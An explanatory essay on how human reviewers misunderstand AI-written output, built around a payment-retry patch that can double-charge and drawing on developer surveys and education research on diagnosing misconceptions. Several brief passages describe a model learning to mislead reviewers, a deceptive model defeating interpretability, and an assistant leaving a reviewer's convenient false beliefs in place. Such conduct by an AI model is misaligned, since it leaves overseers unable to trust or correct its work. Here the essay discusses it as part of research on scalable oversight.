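# Helping Human Reviewers Discover What They Misunderstand About an AI Model's Output

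## How reviewers come to misunderstand AI output

Companies that build AI models rely on people to judge what the models produce. During training, a person compares two answers or marks one as good or bad, and the company uses those judgements to adjust the model. Later, people judge output to measure how well a model performs or to decide whether to use a particular piece of its work, as a software engineer does when approving a change written by an AI coding tool. A reviewer is anyone who judges a model's output, and the author model is the model that produced it. Some reviewers have an assistant, an AI system that helps them judge. It may be a separate system or the author model in another role.

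Reviewers' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgements, but systematic mistakes teach a model the wrong thing, and a model trained on reviewers' approval can learn to mislead them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats systematic error as a research problem in its own right. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists several sources, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning.

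The problem gets harder as models improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach roughly human-level performance. In an example from AISI, a model writes code, and reviewers cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Methods for scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight) try to break a judgement that people cannot make into easier ones that they can. For example, an assistant might help the reviewer, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question.

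To study such methods before models surpass all humans, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which the model outperforms ordinary participants but not experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the experts evaluate the result only at the end.

### A patch that can charge twice

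An online shop's server sends a payment service a request to charge a card $40. A reply usually arrives within a second or two, but sometimes none comes, and the server gives up after a fixed wait. Programmers call this a timeout. Customers complain that their orders fail when it happens, so an engineer asks an AI model for a fix. The model writes a patch, a small change to the shop's program, that resends the payment request after a timeout.

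The reviewer believes that a timeout means no charge went through, so the patch, which retries the request, seems clearly right to them. But a timeout shows only that no reply arrived. The request may have been lost before it reached the payment service, in which case nobody has paid. Or the service may have charged the card and its reply was lost, in which case the patch charges the customer a second time. The usual protection is to send the same identifier with the original request and the retry, so that the payment service can match the two and charge only once. This patch has no identifier, but its tests pass because they simulate a payment service that does nothing on the first request and charges the card on the second, and the reviewer approves it.

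A person looked at the payment code in this case, as engineers particularly want for code of this kind. The software engineer Addy Osmani advises teams to require both a human review of the security threats and a pass with a security tool before they merge AI-written code that touches payments.

If a manager now asks the reviewer to check more carefully, the reviewer rereads the retry loop, confirms that it stops after the right number of attempts and that the amount stays the same, reruns the tests, and finds nothing wrong. The reviewer read every line correctly but started with a false belief, which rereading the code doesn't change. The manager could instead ask what the patch does if the payment service charges the card but its reply never reaches the shop. A reviewer who works through that case will discover the second charge. One who answers that it cannot happen has stated the false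 belief, so someone can address it.

### What a reviewer can be wrong about

This reviewer read the code correctly but misunderstood payments. A colleague who knows about lost replies might still approve the patch after mistaking an order number in the request for the protective identifier. Another might spend only ten seconds on it, convinced that this model never gets payment code wrong. A misunderstanding can therefore concern the output's content or behavior, its subject, or the reliability of the model that wrote it. Pointing to a line of the patch would help with the first, explaining how networks fail with the second, and showing the model's record on similar work with the third. False beliefs about reliability can also lead a reviewer to reject good work because a machine wrote it.

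A reviewer can reach a wrong verdict because of a slip, a gap or a misconception. A slip is a chance error, such as when a reviewer who knows that a request can succeed even when the reply is lost overlooks this on the thirtieth patch of the day. A gap is the absence of any belief, as when a reviewer has never thought about what a timeout implies. A misconception is a stable false belief, and it produces predictable errors. For example, a reviewer who thinks a timeout means nothing happened will probably approve a patch that resends a refund after a timeout. Telling a reviewer to check again is good advice against a slip, and a sentence of information may fill a gap. Neither is likely to help a reviewer with a misconception, who believes they have already checked.

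Such errors can follow a pattern. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions paired with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result and raise an error if it is not. The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way, and experience did not predict who did better.

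The errors clustered on particular assertions, whereas careless slips would have been spread fairly evenly. One function returns the elements that two lists share, each listed once. The incorrect assertion for it kept repeated elements, so it would reject some right answers, but only 10% of participants caught the mistake. For another function, only 18% recognised that the correct assertion was correct. These percentages are rough, because on average only about fourteen people judged each assertion. A shared misreading would produce this pattern, though Kaufman and colleagues did not ask participants in the experiment what they believed. A habit of accepting AI suggestions, one of the explanations they offer, might also produce it, but cannot explain why most people rejected a correct assertion.

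More care helped somewhat, as participants who caught an incorrect assertion had spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. General comments explaining the assertion in plain English did not improve accuracy overall, and comments that left out part of what the assertion required made participants more confident than no comment did.

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They judged an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those they worked through a concrete example on which it failed. But in 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. If that holds more widely, a reviewer in the payment case who doesn't suspect a problem with timeouts has little reason to imagine a lost reply, so someone else has to supply that example.

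### How hard developers find AI-written code to review

Several groups surveyed software developers in 2026 about reviewing AI-written code. Most asked about pull requests, the bundles of changes that a developer submits for a colleague's approval. In the largest, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 2,590 developers at one large software company. Of those who answered the question, 27% said that they meet subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Asked how this had changed since their colleagues began writing with AI, 40% said it had become more common and 26% less. (Each question went to only part of the sample, so the figures rest on a few hundred answers each.)

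In an interview, one developer described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way people view their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Interviewees said that such changes may pass every test and that seeing the harm takes knowledge of the product, which makes them similar to the payment patch. The colleague who submits the change may not be much help either. 24% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change. Reviewers then lose a conversation that might have revealed their own false beliefs.

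In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, tools that carry out programming tasks over many steps. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had trouble with large changes or changes across many files. Most (69%) said line-by-line review cannot keep up with the agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers know their understanding is incomplete, which is a different problem from misunderstanding code while feeling sure of it.

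In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 61% of 1,149 developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but is not reliable. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about the subject, describes this problem as camouflage, because polished code makes a defect look like correct work. In Sonar's survey, 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. Only 48% said they always check AI code before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in these results, and it ran the survey in October 2025, before the models that developers use now.

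*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, using matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. When an open question asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 of 225 respondents (70.2%) described them as harder, but the wording invited that answer. On a balanced scale, which is more reliable, 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code and 11.3% wanted less.

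Rahman and colleagues also asked what most often persuades reviewers that they have checked enough. For human-written code, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written code, only 23.8% chose tests, while 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. This seems wise, because a test can easily share the mistake of the code it checks, but it also makes the verdict depend more on what the reviewer believes. A developer who reasons carefully from a mistaken belief about timeouts will confidently approve the payment patch.

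Reviewers can distrust AI-written code even when it passes every automated check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, for all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept a passing change without further explanation if AI had written it. The gap was widest for refactors, which rewrite code without altering its behaviour. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller.

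Developers reported all of these figures themselves. The figures show that reviewers often receive plausible but faulty code and find it hard work to review. None of these surveys measured how many wrong approvals come from a misconception rather than from haste or ignorance.

### Where the proposal comes from

Good teachers work out what a student has misunderstood before they explain. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that language models do the same for their users. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does, and researchers usually pursue it by inspecting the model's internal workings. Kim and colleagues want the model to help with the explaining. They call a method agentic interpretability if, over a conversation of several turns, it takes the initiative in helping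 a person form a better mental model of the language model, and does so by building and using a mental model of that person.

They break this into three components:

- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications that nobody asked for, suggests things to explore, and changes its approach as it infers what the user needs.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** Understanding builds up through an extended dialogue, with room to refine and clarify.
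- **A mutual mental model.** The model maintains a representation of what the user knows and understands, including the user's "potential misconceptions" about the topic, and chooses its explanations accordingly. The user, meanwhile, forms a picture of the model.

A model's representation of its user can be implicit, as when the model takes account of the user's earlier remark that they are unfamiliar with gravitational waves. It can also be explicit, such as an organised map of what the user has said they understand and find confusing. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a representation, a model has to guess what its user needs, and its success depends on luck or verbosity. A reviewer model is an assistant's representation of a reviewer's beliefs.

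Kim and colleagues would test people's understanding by asking them to make predictions. A person might learn in conversation that a model favours flowery answers, then try to predict which new answers the model will rate highly. The question about the lost reply likewise asks the reviewer to predict what the patch will do.

Still, the paper argues for a research direction with hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. It is meant to help people understand the model, whereas the payment reviewer is wrong about payments. We can reasonably hope that a conversation that can uncover a false belief about a model could also uncover one about a timeout, but that is an extrapolation.

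Agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues concede that it may be the wrong tool when a model deceives successfully. For high-stakes safety work, they think inspecting the model's internals may fit better. They add that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways. As a partial remedy, they suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, so that its explanations have to match what the researchers observe. Even an ordinary long conversation gives a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself. But the limitation still applies directly to oversight, which exists because nobody can take a model's cooperation for granted. An assistant with an accurate model of its reviewer could use it to leave the reviewer's convenient false beliefs in place.

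In its agenda, AISI considers reviewer error in the context of training. It assumes that the author model knows more than the reviewers and that the quality of its output is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. AISI asks whether reviewers' judgements would improve training more if confident ones counted for more, and whether it helps to pool several reviewers' answers, let reviewers discuss a case first, or give them more time, though more time per case means fewer judgements to train on. It also asks whether reviewers can better tell right answers from wrong ones if they can question the author model, and whether people choose the most informative questions. Reviewers with assistants may under-rely on them by ignoring correct help or over-rely on them by following incorrect help, and AISI asks which they tend to do.

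The assertion experiment gives some reason to doubt the simpler remedies. Participants were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so weighting answers by confidence would have gained little. Pooling answers removes chance errors, but not a mistake that nine people in ten make. Letting reviewers question the author model comes closer to what the payment case needs, but a reviewer has to think of the lost reply before they can ask about it.

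## How education research diagnoses a misconception

Much like the reviewer of the payment patch, a pupil who has learned a wrong method of subtraction repeats the mistake when checking the work. Someone else has to work out the method from the pupil's answers. In the 1970s researchers began writing computer programs to do this, and subtraction became one of the skills they analysed most closely.

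### Finding the bug in a pupil's method

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil whose arithmetic seemed random to his teacher for much of a school year. When he added 2,975 and 1,828, he got 3,191 instead of 4,803. But he had a method. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. Since 5 and 8 make 13, he wrote 1. He then wrote 9 for 7 and 2, 1 for 9 and 8 (which make 17), and 3 for 2 and 1. The numbers came from a word problem, which he had understood correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication. In the researchers' experience, pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

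Brown and colleagues diagnosed such errors by representing a skill as a network of procedures. Subtraction breaks down into setting out the numbers, working through the columns, finding the difference in each column, and borrowing. Borrowing breaks down further into taking one from the next column and adding ten to the current one. For each correct procedure, the researchers wrote an average of two or three faulty versions, which they called bugs. When a bug replaces the correct procedure, a program running the network subtracts as a pupil with that bug would. To diagnose a pupil, the program tries each bug, then combinations of bugs, until it reproduces the pupil's answers. This test is demanding because the bug must predict both which answers are wrong and the exact digits of each wrong answer.

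The search can find only faults that the network covers. For example, some pupils write 9s that look like 7s and later misread them. No bug in the network will explain their answers unless the researchers included copying out the problem as one of its procedures.

Brown and colleagues also made a game, BUGGY, in which the computer plays a pupil with a bug and teachers set it problems until they think they have found the fault. When the computer answered 13 to 17 + 5, one team decided that the pupil was adding together the digits of any column total of ten or more, so that 7 + 5 became 12 and then 3. Their theory fitted the next two problems they set, which were much like the first. But it predicted 51 for 21 + 39, and the computer answered 15. Adding every digit in the problem gives both 15 here and 13 for 17 + 5. Until then, the team had tried only problems on which both faults lead to the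 same answer. If they had stopped there, they would have taught the pupil to fix the wrong mistake.

A later program, DEBUGGY, took over the teacher's role and diagnosed real pupils. *Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987) reports that DEBUGGY's library of bugs came from 1,325 pupils who took a 15-item subtraction test. The library held 110 primitive bugs, each a single faulty step, and 20 common combinations. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) explains that DEBUGGY used the types of error in a pupil's answers to pick out likely bugs and then gathered evidence for each. This avoided testing every possible combination, which would be slow because 110 bugs make 5,995 pairs and 215,820 triples.

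Researchers have catalogued errors in other skills in the same way. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced From Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) lists studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. In algebra, Derek Sleeman and colleagues wrote wrong methods as mal-rules, incorrect rules that a program can apply alongside the correct ones. For example, a pupil might move a number across the equals sign without changing its sign, turning x + 3 = 8 into x = 8 + 3.

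These systems could not explain many pupils' errors. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that subtraction programs failed for about 50% of the children they analysed. Some of those children were probably making slips, and others may have had bugs that nobody had listed or may have changed their method during the test.

Successfully matching a pupil's errors to a known pattern also doesn't show what the pupil understands. Orey gave five eight-year-olds a subtraction test, then interviewed each of them about the ideas behind it. He found no clear connection between the two diagnoses. Five children are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Orey and Burton also found that diagnoses from error patterns were unrelated to those from the fuller interview method, which they considered more appropriate. These findings don't show whether either kind of diagnosis helps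 a teacher.

Langley and colleagues define a bug as a fault in a procedure and a misconception as a false belief about the subject. A pupil who borrows ten without taking it from the next column may not realise that the ten has to come from somewhere, or may know this but have memorised the steps wrongly. Langley and colleagues suspect that misconceptions cause bugs, although they cite contrary evidence from one experiment. They think teachers should address the misconception whenever they can. By the same distinction, a reviewer who habitually skips the error-handling code has something like a bug, and one who thinks a timeout means no charge has a misconception, though both might approve the payment patch.

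### Questions that tell errors apart

Suppose a teacher suspects that a pupil has one of two bugs. A pupil with the first takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. This is the most common subtraction bug, with 124 cases in the counts that Langley and colleagues reproduce. A pupil with the second borrows ten when necessary but does not reduce the next column by one (22 cases). The pupil's answer depends on the method and on the problem:

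| Problem | Correct method | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 − 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 71 − 46 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |

The first problem needs no borrowing, so a pupil with either bug would get full marks on a whole page of such problems. The second reveals an error but not which bug caused it, because 6 − 1 and 11 − 6 are both 5. Only 52 − 38 gives a different answer for each method, which makes it a good diagnostic question.

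Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, warns of the same problem with fractions. Some pupils always add 10 to the numerator when they borrow from the whole number. This gives the right answer for 4 3/10 − 1 7/10, because one whole is ten tenths, but the wrong answer for 4 1/5 − 1 3/5, where they should add 5. About 2.8% of the seventh and eighth graders in one study made this mistake, and a test that used only tenths would have missed all of them.

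Even a well-chosen question leaves some doubt. A pupil who answers 26 to 52 − 38 probably took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, but a pupil who knows the correct method might write 26 by accident. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence, accounts for both possibilities. The teacher first assigns each kind of pupil a probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability that such a pupil would answer 26. The teacher then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

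To take some made-up numbers, suppose the priors are 0.60 for the correct method, 0.25 for the smaller digit from the larger, and 0.15 for borrowing without reducing the next column. A pupil with the second of these methods will answer 26 unless they slip, so its likelihood is 0.90. The other two lead to 26 only by accident, so each gets 0.02. The probability that the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger is then:

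(0.25 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.02) = 0.225 ÷ 0.240 ≈ 0.94

The probability of the correct method falls from 0.60 to 0.05, and that of the other bug from 0.15 to about 0.01, so the teacher can be nearly sure of the pupil's method after a single answer. If the teacher had instead set 71 − 46 and the pupil had answered 35, the likelihood of that answer would be 0.02 under the correct method and 0.90 under each bug. The two bugs would then have probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.36, so the teacher would know that the pupil needed help but would still be unsure what kind. An answer of 33 to 67 − 34 would leave all three probabilities unchanged, because it is equally likely under each method.

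Tatsuoka's statistical model, rule space, uses this kind of reasoning to sort pupils by their patterns of right and wrong answers. Like the example, it relies on a list of errors that researchers have already identified. If the pupil has an unlisted error that also produces 26, the teacher will be 94% sure of the wrong diagnosis. Adding "something else" to the list helps, and this option should have a substantial prior because programs failed to diagnose about half of children. But its likelihood is a guess, because nobody knows which answers an unknown error would produce.

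### Deriving bugs instead of listing them

A library of bugs also does not explain why pupils make these mistakes and not others. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) tried to derive the bugs from a few general principles. They begin with the correct procedure, written as a short list of rules, and delete a rule to represent something a pupil has forgotten or never learned. A pupil following the remaining rules may then reach a step they cannot carry out, called an impasse. A computer would normally stop there, but a pupil improvises a way to continue, called a repair.

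Suppose a pupil solving 52 − 38 lacks the rule for when to borrow. They reach 2 − 8 and get stuck. One repair is to swap the digits, which gives 6 in that column and 26 as the answer. Another is to reason that if you have two apples and someone takes eight, you have none left, which gives 0 in that column and 20 as the answer. A third is to give up. Researchers have seen pupils do all three.

Borrowing without reducing the next column has a simpler origin. A pupil who is missing the rule for taking 1 from the next column never reaches an impasse. In 52 − 38, they add ten to the 2, subtract 8 to get 4, move on to 5 − 3, and write 24 without noticing anything odd.

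Pupils also reject some repairs because the result looks wrong to them. Brown and VanLehn represent this with rules they call critics, such as "an answer should not have a gap in the middle". Critics stop the theory from predicting procedures that no pupil would use. But the rule against gaps also excludes a bug that some pupils do have, in which they leave a column blank whenever they would need to borrow.

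The theory generated 33 procedures. One was correct, 21 were known bugs, and ten were bugs that nobody had yet observed. The last was absurd, since a pupil using it would borrow perfectly, even across zeros, but stop after the first column. Only 16 of the procedures were known bugs when Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory in September 1979, and researchers found several more within three months. This is good evidence that the theory is at least partly right about how pupils go wrong.

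However, those 21 were fewer than a quarter of the 89 bugs that researchers had observed by then. Brown and VanLehn raised the number to 43 by adding nine conditions that could cause an impasse, but they left these conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data. They wanted an alternative to their own catalogue, which they elsewhere call ad hoc, and a theory they could adjust to fit any bug would have been little better.

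VanLehn later asked where the incomplete procedures come from. Some pupils take the test before their teacher has covered everything in it. Others generalise too far from examples, such as a pupil who borrows when the top digit equals the bottom one as well as when it is smaller. VanLehn argues that pupils learn arithmetic mainly from worked examples, and less from what the teacher tells them. The payment reviewer might have formed their belief in a similar way, from years of timeouts in which the other server was down.

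### Concept inventories and two-tier tests

Much of what schools teach can't be written as a program with a faulty part. For such subjects, researchers developed concept inventories, multiple-choice tests whose wrong options each match a known misconception. They draw these options from the common wrong answers students give to open questions. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. One question describes a collision between a large truck and a small car. Many students answer that the truck exerts the greater force, but the two forces are equal.

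An ordinary test shows how many questions a student got wrong, and a concept inventory also suggests why. A similar multiple-choice question for reviewers might ask whether a timeout means that a payment failed, that it succeeded, or that it could have done either. The first option matches the belief that led the reviewer to approve the patch.

But people also guess, or choose the right option for a bad reason. In two-tier tests, which the science educator David Treagust helped to establish in the 1980s, people answer a question and then give their reason, usually chosen from a list that includes known misconceptions. Suppose the first question is whether the payment patch can safely resend the request. Two reviewers say yes, one because they think a timeout means that no charge went through, and the other because they think the request carries a protective identifier. They need different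 corrections, since the first is wrong about payments and the second has misread the code. A third reviewer says no because they think nobody should trust AI with payment code. This reviewer is right to reject the patch, but would reject a correct one for the same reason.

Both kinds of test work only if someone has already found out what people tend to get wrong. Listing the options can also suggest beliefs that people didn't already hold. A reviewer with no belief about timeouts may pick the most plausible option and appear to have a misconception.

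### When errors are unstable

These methods are most useful when people keep the same wrong ideas for a while, but often they do not. VanLehn reports that pupils' bugs come and go over short periods, often without any teaching and sometimes in the middle of a test. When one bug replaces another, researchers call it "bug migration". Brown and VanLehn first reacted to signs of it with "shock and disbelief", because they had assumed that bugs in people were as stable as bugs in computer programs.

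Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, raised a more fundamental objection. In his view, which he calls knowledge in pieces, beginners have many small intuitions rather than coherent false theories. Each intuition is useful in some situations, and beginners combine them on the spot to answer a question. For example, many people say that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the sun. Some of them may never have thought about it before, and the question may have reminded them that things feel hotter up close, which is true of a fire. If so, they formed the belief while answering the question that was supposed to reveal it. If asked instead why Australia has summer in December, they might give a different explanation. It would also be a mistake to tell them that their intuition is false, because they need to learn where it applies.

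One reply, from repair theory, is that a stable fault can lie beneath unstable errors. In one of VanLehn's examples, a pupil who has not learned how to borrow from a zero tries 305 − 109, where the correct answer is 196. They need to take 1 from the 0 in the middle column and cannot, which the theory calls an impasse. They might repair it by skipping that step, which gives 206, or by taking the 1 from the 3 instead, which gives 106. A pupil who does one on Monday and the other on Wednesday seems to have changed bugs, but lacks the same knowledge on both days. The theory therefore predicts that pupils will switch mostly among different repairs to the same impasse. Brown and VanLehn had only anecdotes to support this in 1980, but VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a 1982 study confirmed it. A teacher should therefore look for what the pupil is missing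 rather than the particular way they got around it.

There is also some evidence that pupils change methods less often than this suggests. According to Orey, an earlier study by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea found that pupils changed procedure in only two of 51 test papers. Langley and colleagues built a program, ACM, that allows for such changes by starting a new model of the pupil when the current one cannot explain the next answer. It correctly detected a switch partway through a test, although the answers came from the researchers, not a real pupil.

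This is compatible with diSessa's account, because his examples are mostly explanations of the physical world, while subtraction is a routine that pupils practise every week. Reviewers' beliefs could be of either kind. An engineer who handles failed payments every day may have a firm belief about timeouts, while one who has never worked on payments may make up a view when asked. One way to tell which is to ask about a case that looks different but depends on the same belief, such as a patch that resends a refund. A reviewer who makes the same mistake about both cases probably has a misconception, but one who gets the refund right may only need a reminder that the two are alike.

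### What reviewing lacks

A teacher who sets 52 − 38 knows that the answer is 14, but people reviewing AI output often don't yet know the right verdict. When a reviewer's answer differs from what an AI assistant predicted, the reviewer may have a misconception, or the assistant may be wrong. This is less of a problem for the payment patch, because an engineer can simulate a lost reply and count the charges. It is a serious problem for work that nobody can test so directly, which is where oversight most needs help.

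The subtraction researchers also had a catalogue of errors, which they built from thousands of tests of a skill that changes very little. Reviewers judge many kinds of work, and the typical faults in that work may change with each new model. ACM doesn't need a catalogue. It works out which sequence of steps would lead to a pupil's answer, then infers when the pupil takes each step. It reproduced the eleven most common subtraction bugs from twenty answers each. But these answers were again idealised, and the researchers still had to list every step a pupil could take. Few reviewing tasks have such a list. A language model might be able to suggest plausible misconceptions without a catalogue or a list of steps, if it is good enough at diagnosis.

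Finally, DEBUGGY had each pupil's answers to 15 similar problems, and each answer was informative because it could be any of a hundred numbers of up to two digits. That is why 26 and 24 can point to different bugs. A reviewer often sees a particular kind of problem only once, and either approves or rejects the patch. If approval is equally likely under several false beliefs, it doesn't help show which of them the reviewer has, just as 33 didn't help distinguish the two bugs. To learn more, someone has to ask the reviewer what they expect the patch to do.

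Researchers have also tried to diagnose people without asking them questions. *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities* (Burton and Brown, 1979) describes a program that coaches pupils while they play an arithmetic board game. The program cannot keep interrupting with test questions, so it compares each move with the moves an expert would consider. In one position, a pupil combines the numbers 2, 1 and 2 to move four spaces. Moving one space would have sent the opponent back, moving two would have reached a town and earned a bonus, and moving six would have reached a shortcut. The pupil may not have known one of these rules, or may not have seen how to make the right number. The coach looks for a skill that the better moves require and that the pupil has also failed to use in earlier moves.

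Burton and Brown point out that failing to use a skill is evidence of weakness only if an expert in the same position would have used it. Similarly, a reviewer's failure to look for an identifier in the payment request is evidence of weakness only if an expert reviewer would have looked for one. To judge this, an assistant would need an expert's review of the same patch. A company could afford expert reviews for a sample of its patches, but probably not for all of them.

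## Getting reviewers to show what they think

Reviewers with quite different misunderstandings can all approve the payment patch, so a verdict reveals little about what a reviewer believes. To learn that, someone has to get the reviewer to say or do something that depends on the belief. The reviewer could explain the patch, predict what it will do in a particular case, answer questions about it, or give reasons for the verdict.

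### What people do unprompted

People seldom do these things unprompted. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked researchers who write code to describe one recent task they had used AI for, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. The respondents, most of whom worked at US universities, answered in the summer of 2025. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% looking at its output, and 19.4% reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, 2.8% asking the AI to explain the code, and 2.0% asking another person to check it. Experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners.

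The payment patch runs without errors, so running it would not have helped its reviewer. Running code is a much better check if the person first works out what the result should be. One respondent made two small data files with obvious answers and tried the code on them. In 7.5% of accounts, respondents mentioned comparing the output with a known result. Many others said only that the code worked, which could mean that it gave the right answer or just that it didn't crash. These are recollections of a single task, so people may have made checks that they didn't think worth mentioning.

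Respondents also rated how confident they were that they could judge the output. Those who reported more kinds of checks were no more confident than the rest (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Confidence was more closely related to trust in the AI tool (0.33) and to respondents' belief that they could have done the task without it (0.30). A manager therefore can't infer much about how a reviewer checked a patch from how confident the reviewer feels.

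### Explaining the output back

Clinicians use teach-back to find out what a patient has misunderstood. The systematic review *Teach-back* defines it as a process in which a clinician explains something and the patient then explains it back or demonstrates it. The clinician clears up any misunderstanding and checks again. The second check matters because a patient can agree with a correction without understanding it, as easily as with the original explanation.

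Results for teach-back have been mixed. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies of teach-back with patients about to go home. Patients understood and remembered more but were less satisfied, and in one study they found the method "condescending". For surgery, *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive ways of informing patients, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work best. But according to *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and their care partners found no consistent effect on knowledge, though people became more confident in managing their health and followed advice better. All of this meta-analysis's evidence was of low or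 very low certainty. Studies also differ in what they count as teach-back.

These results concern what patients know or do after the whole cycle. They don't show how often the explaining-back step reveals a specific false belief, which would matter most for reviewers.

A reviewer might accurately explain the payment patch by saying, "It waits for a reply, sends the request again if none comes, and stops after the last permitted attempt." If the reviewer had mistaken the order number for a protective identifier, they would probably have said so, and a listener who knew the code could have corrected them. But the belief about timeouts concerns payments, so an accurate summary of the code can leave it out. Patients in teach-back repeat what a clinician has just told them, but nobody has told this reviewer how networks fail. To uncover the belief about timeouts, the listener has to ask why it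 is safe to send the request again.

Teach-back takes up the reviewer's time and that of someone who knows the right explanation. An assistant could save the second person's time by doing the listening. But if the assistant has already summarised the patch, the reviewer can pass by repeating the summary. Reviewers may also resent the exercise, as some patients did, especially if they have years of experience and the assistant asks about every change. Even in medicine, where many consider teach-back good practice, only 17.0% of the internal medicine residents in a 2021 survey said they routinely ask patients to explain their discharge plans. A company that wanted its reviewers to do something similar would probably have to build it into the review process.

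### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trying to explain something can also change how well people think they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people greatly overestimate their ability to explain how ordinary things work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe how Rozenblit and Keil tested this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of what causes what, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than they had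 before. Other researchers later used two of the original studies to calculate an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.49, meaning that ratings fell by about half the typical spread between participants. People overestimated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, on film plots, and on procedures such as cooking pasta.

Gaviria and Corredor found a similar effect with Colombian history. In their experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of eight events, such as the founding of the FARC guerrilla movement, and then tried to explain one of them. Their ratings for that event fell by an average of 0.99 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.66). The fall was smaller among students who had taken university courses on the country's history, perhaps because they had already had to explain such events.

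The usual interpretation is that people notice the particular gaps in their explanation. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, cast doubt on this by asking participants to rate the things they had not explained as well. One of their experiments had 327 participants, who all rated six devices twice. In between, some tried to explain one device, while others copied out a description of a bedroom:

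| What participants rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| The five devices they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| All six devices, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 |

Trying to explain a zip made people less sure that they understood helicopters. In a further experiment, explaining a device also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood snow or trade with China. The table also suggests that about half of the usual fall in ratings comes from rating the same thing twice. The dissertation *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports an illusion of understanding for film plots, contrary to the earlier research, and no illusion in one experiment that included common procedures.

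A reviewer who feels less sure after explaining a patch may therefore have found a hole in their reasoning, or may just feel less confident in general. A general drop in confidence could make them slower to approve good patches as well as bad ones.

The illusion also concerns gaps in understanding more than misconceptions. The payment reviewer can explain that no reply came, so no charge went through, so it is safe to try again. One of these steps is false, but none seems to be missing, so the reviewer could explain the patch fluently and finish as confident as before. The explanation is still useful because someone else can see the false step.

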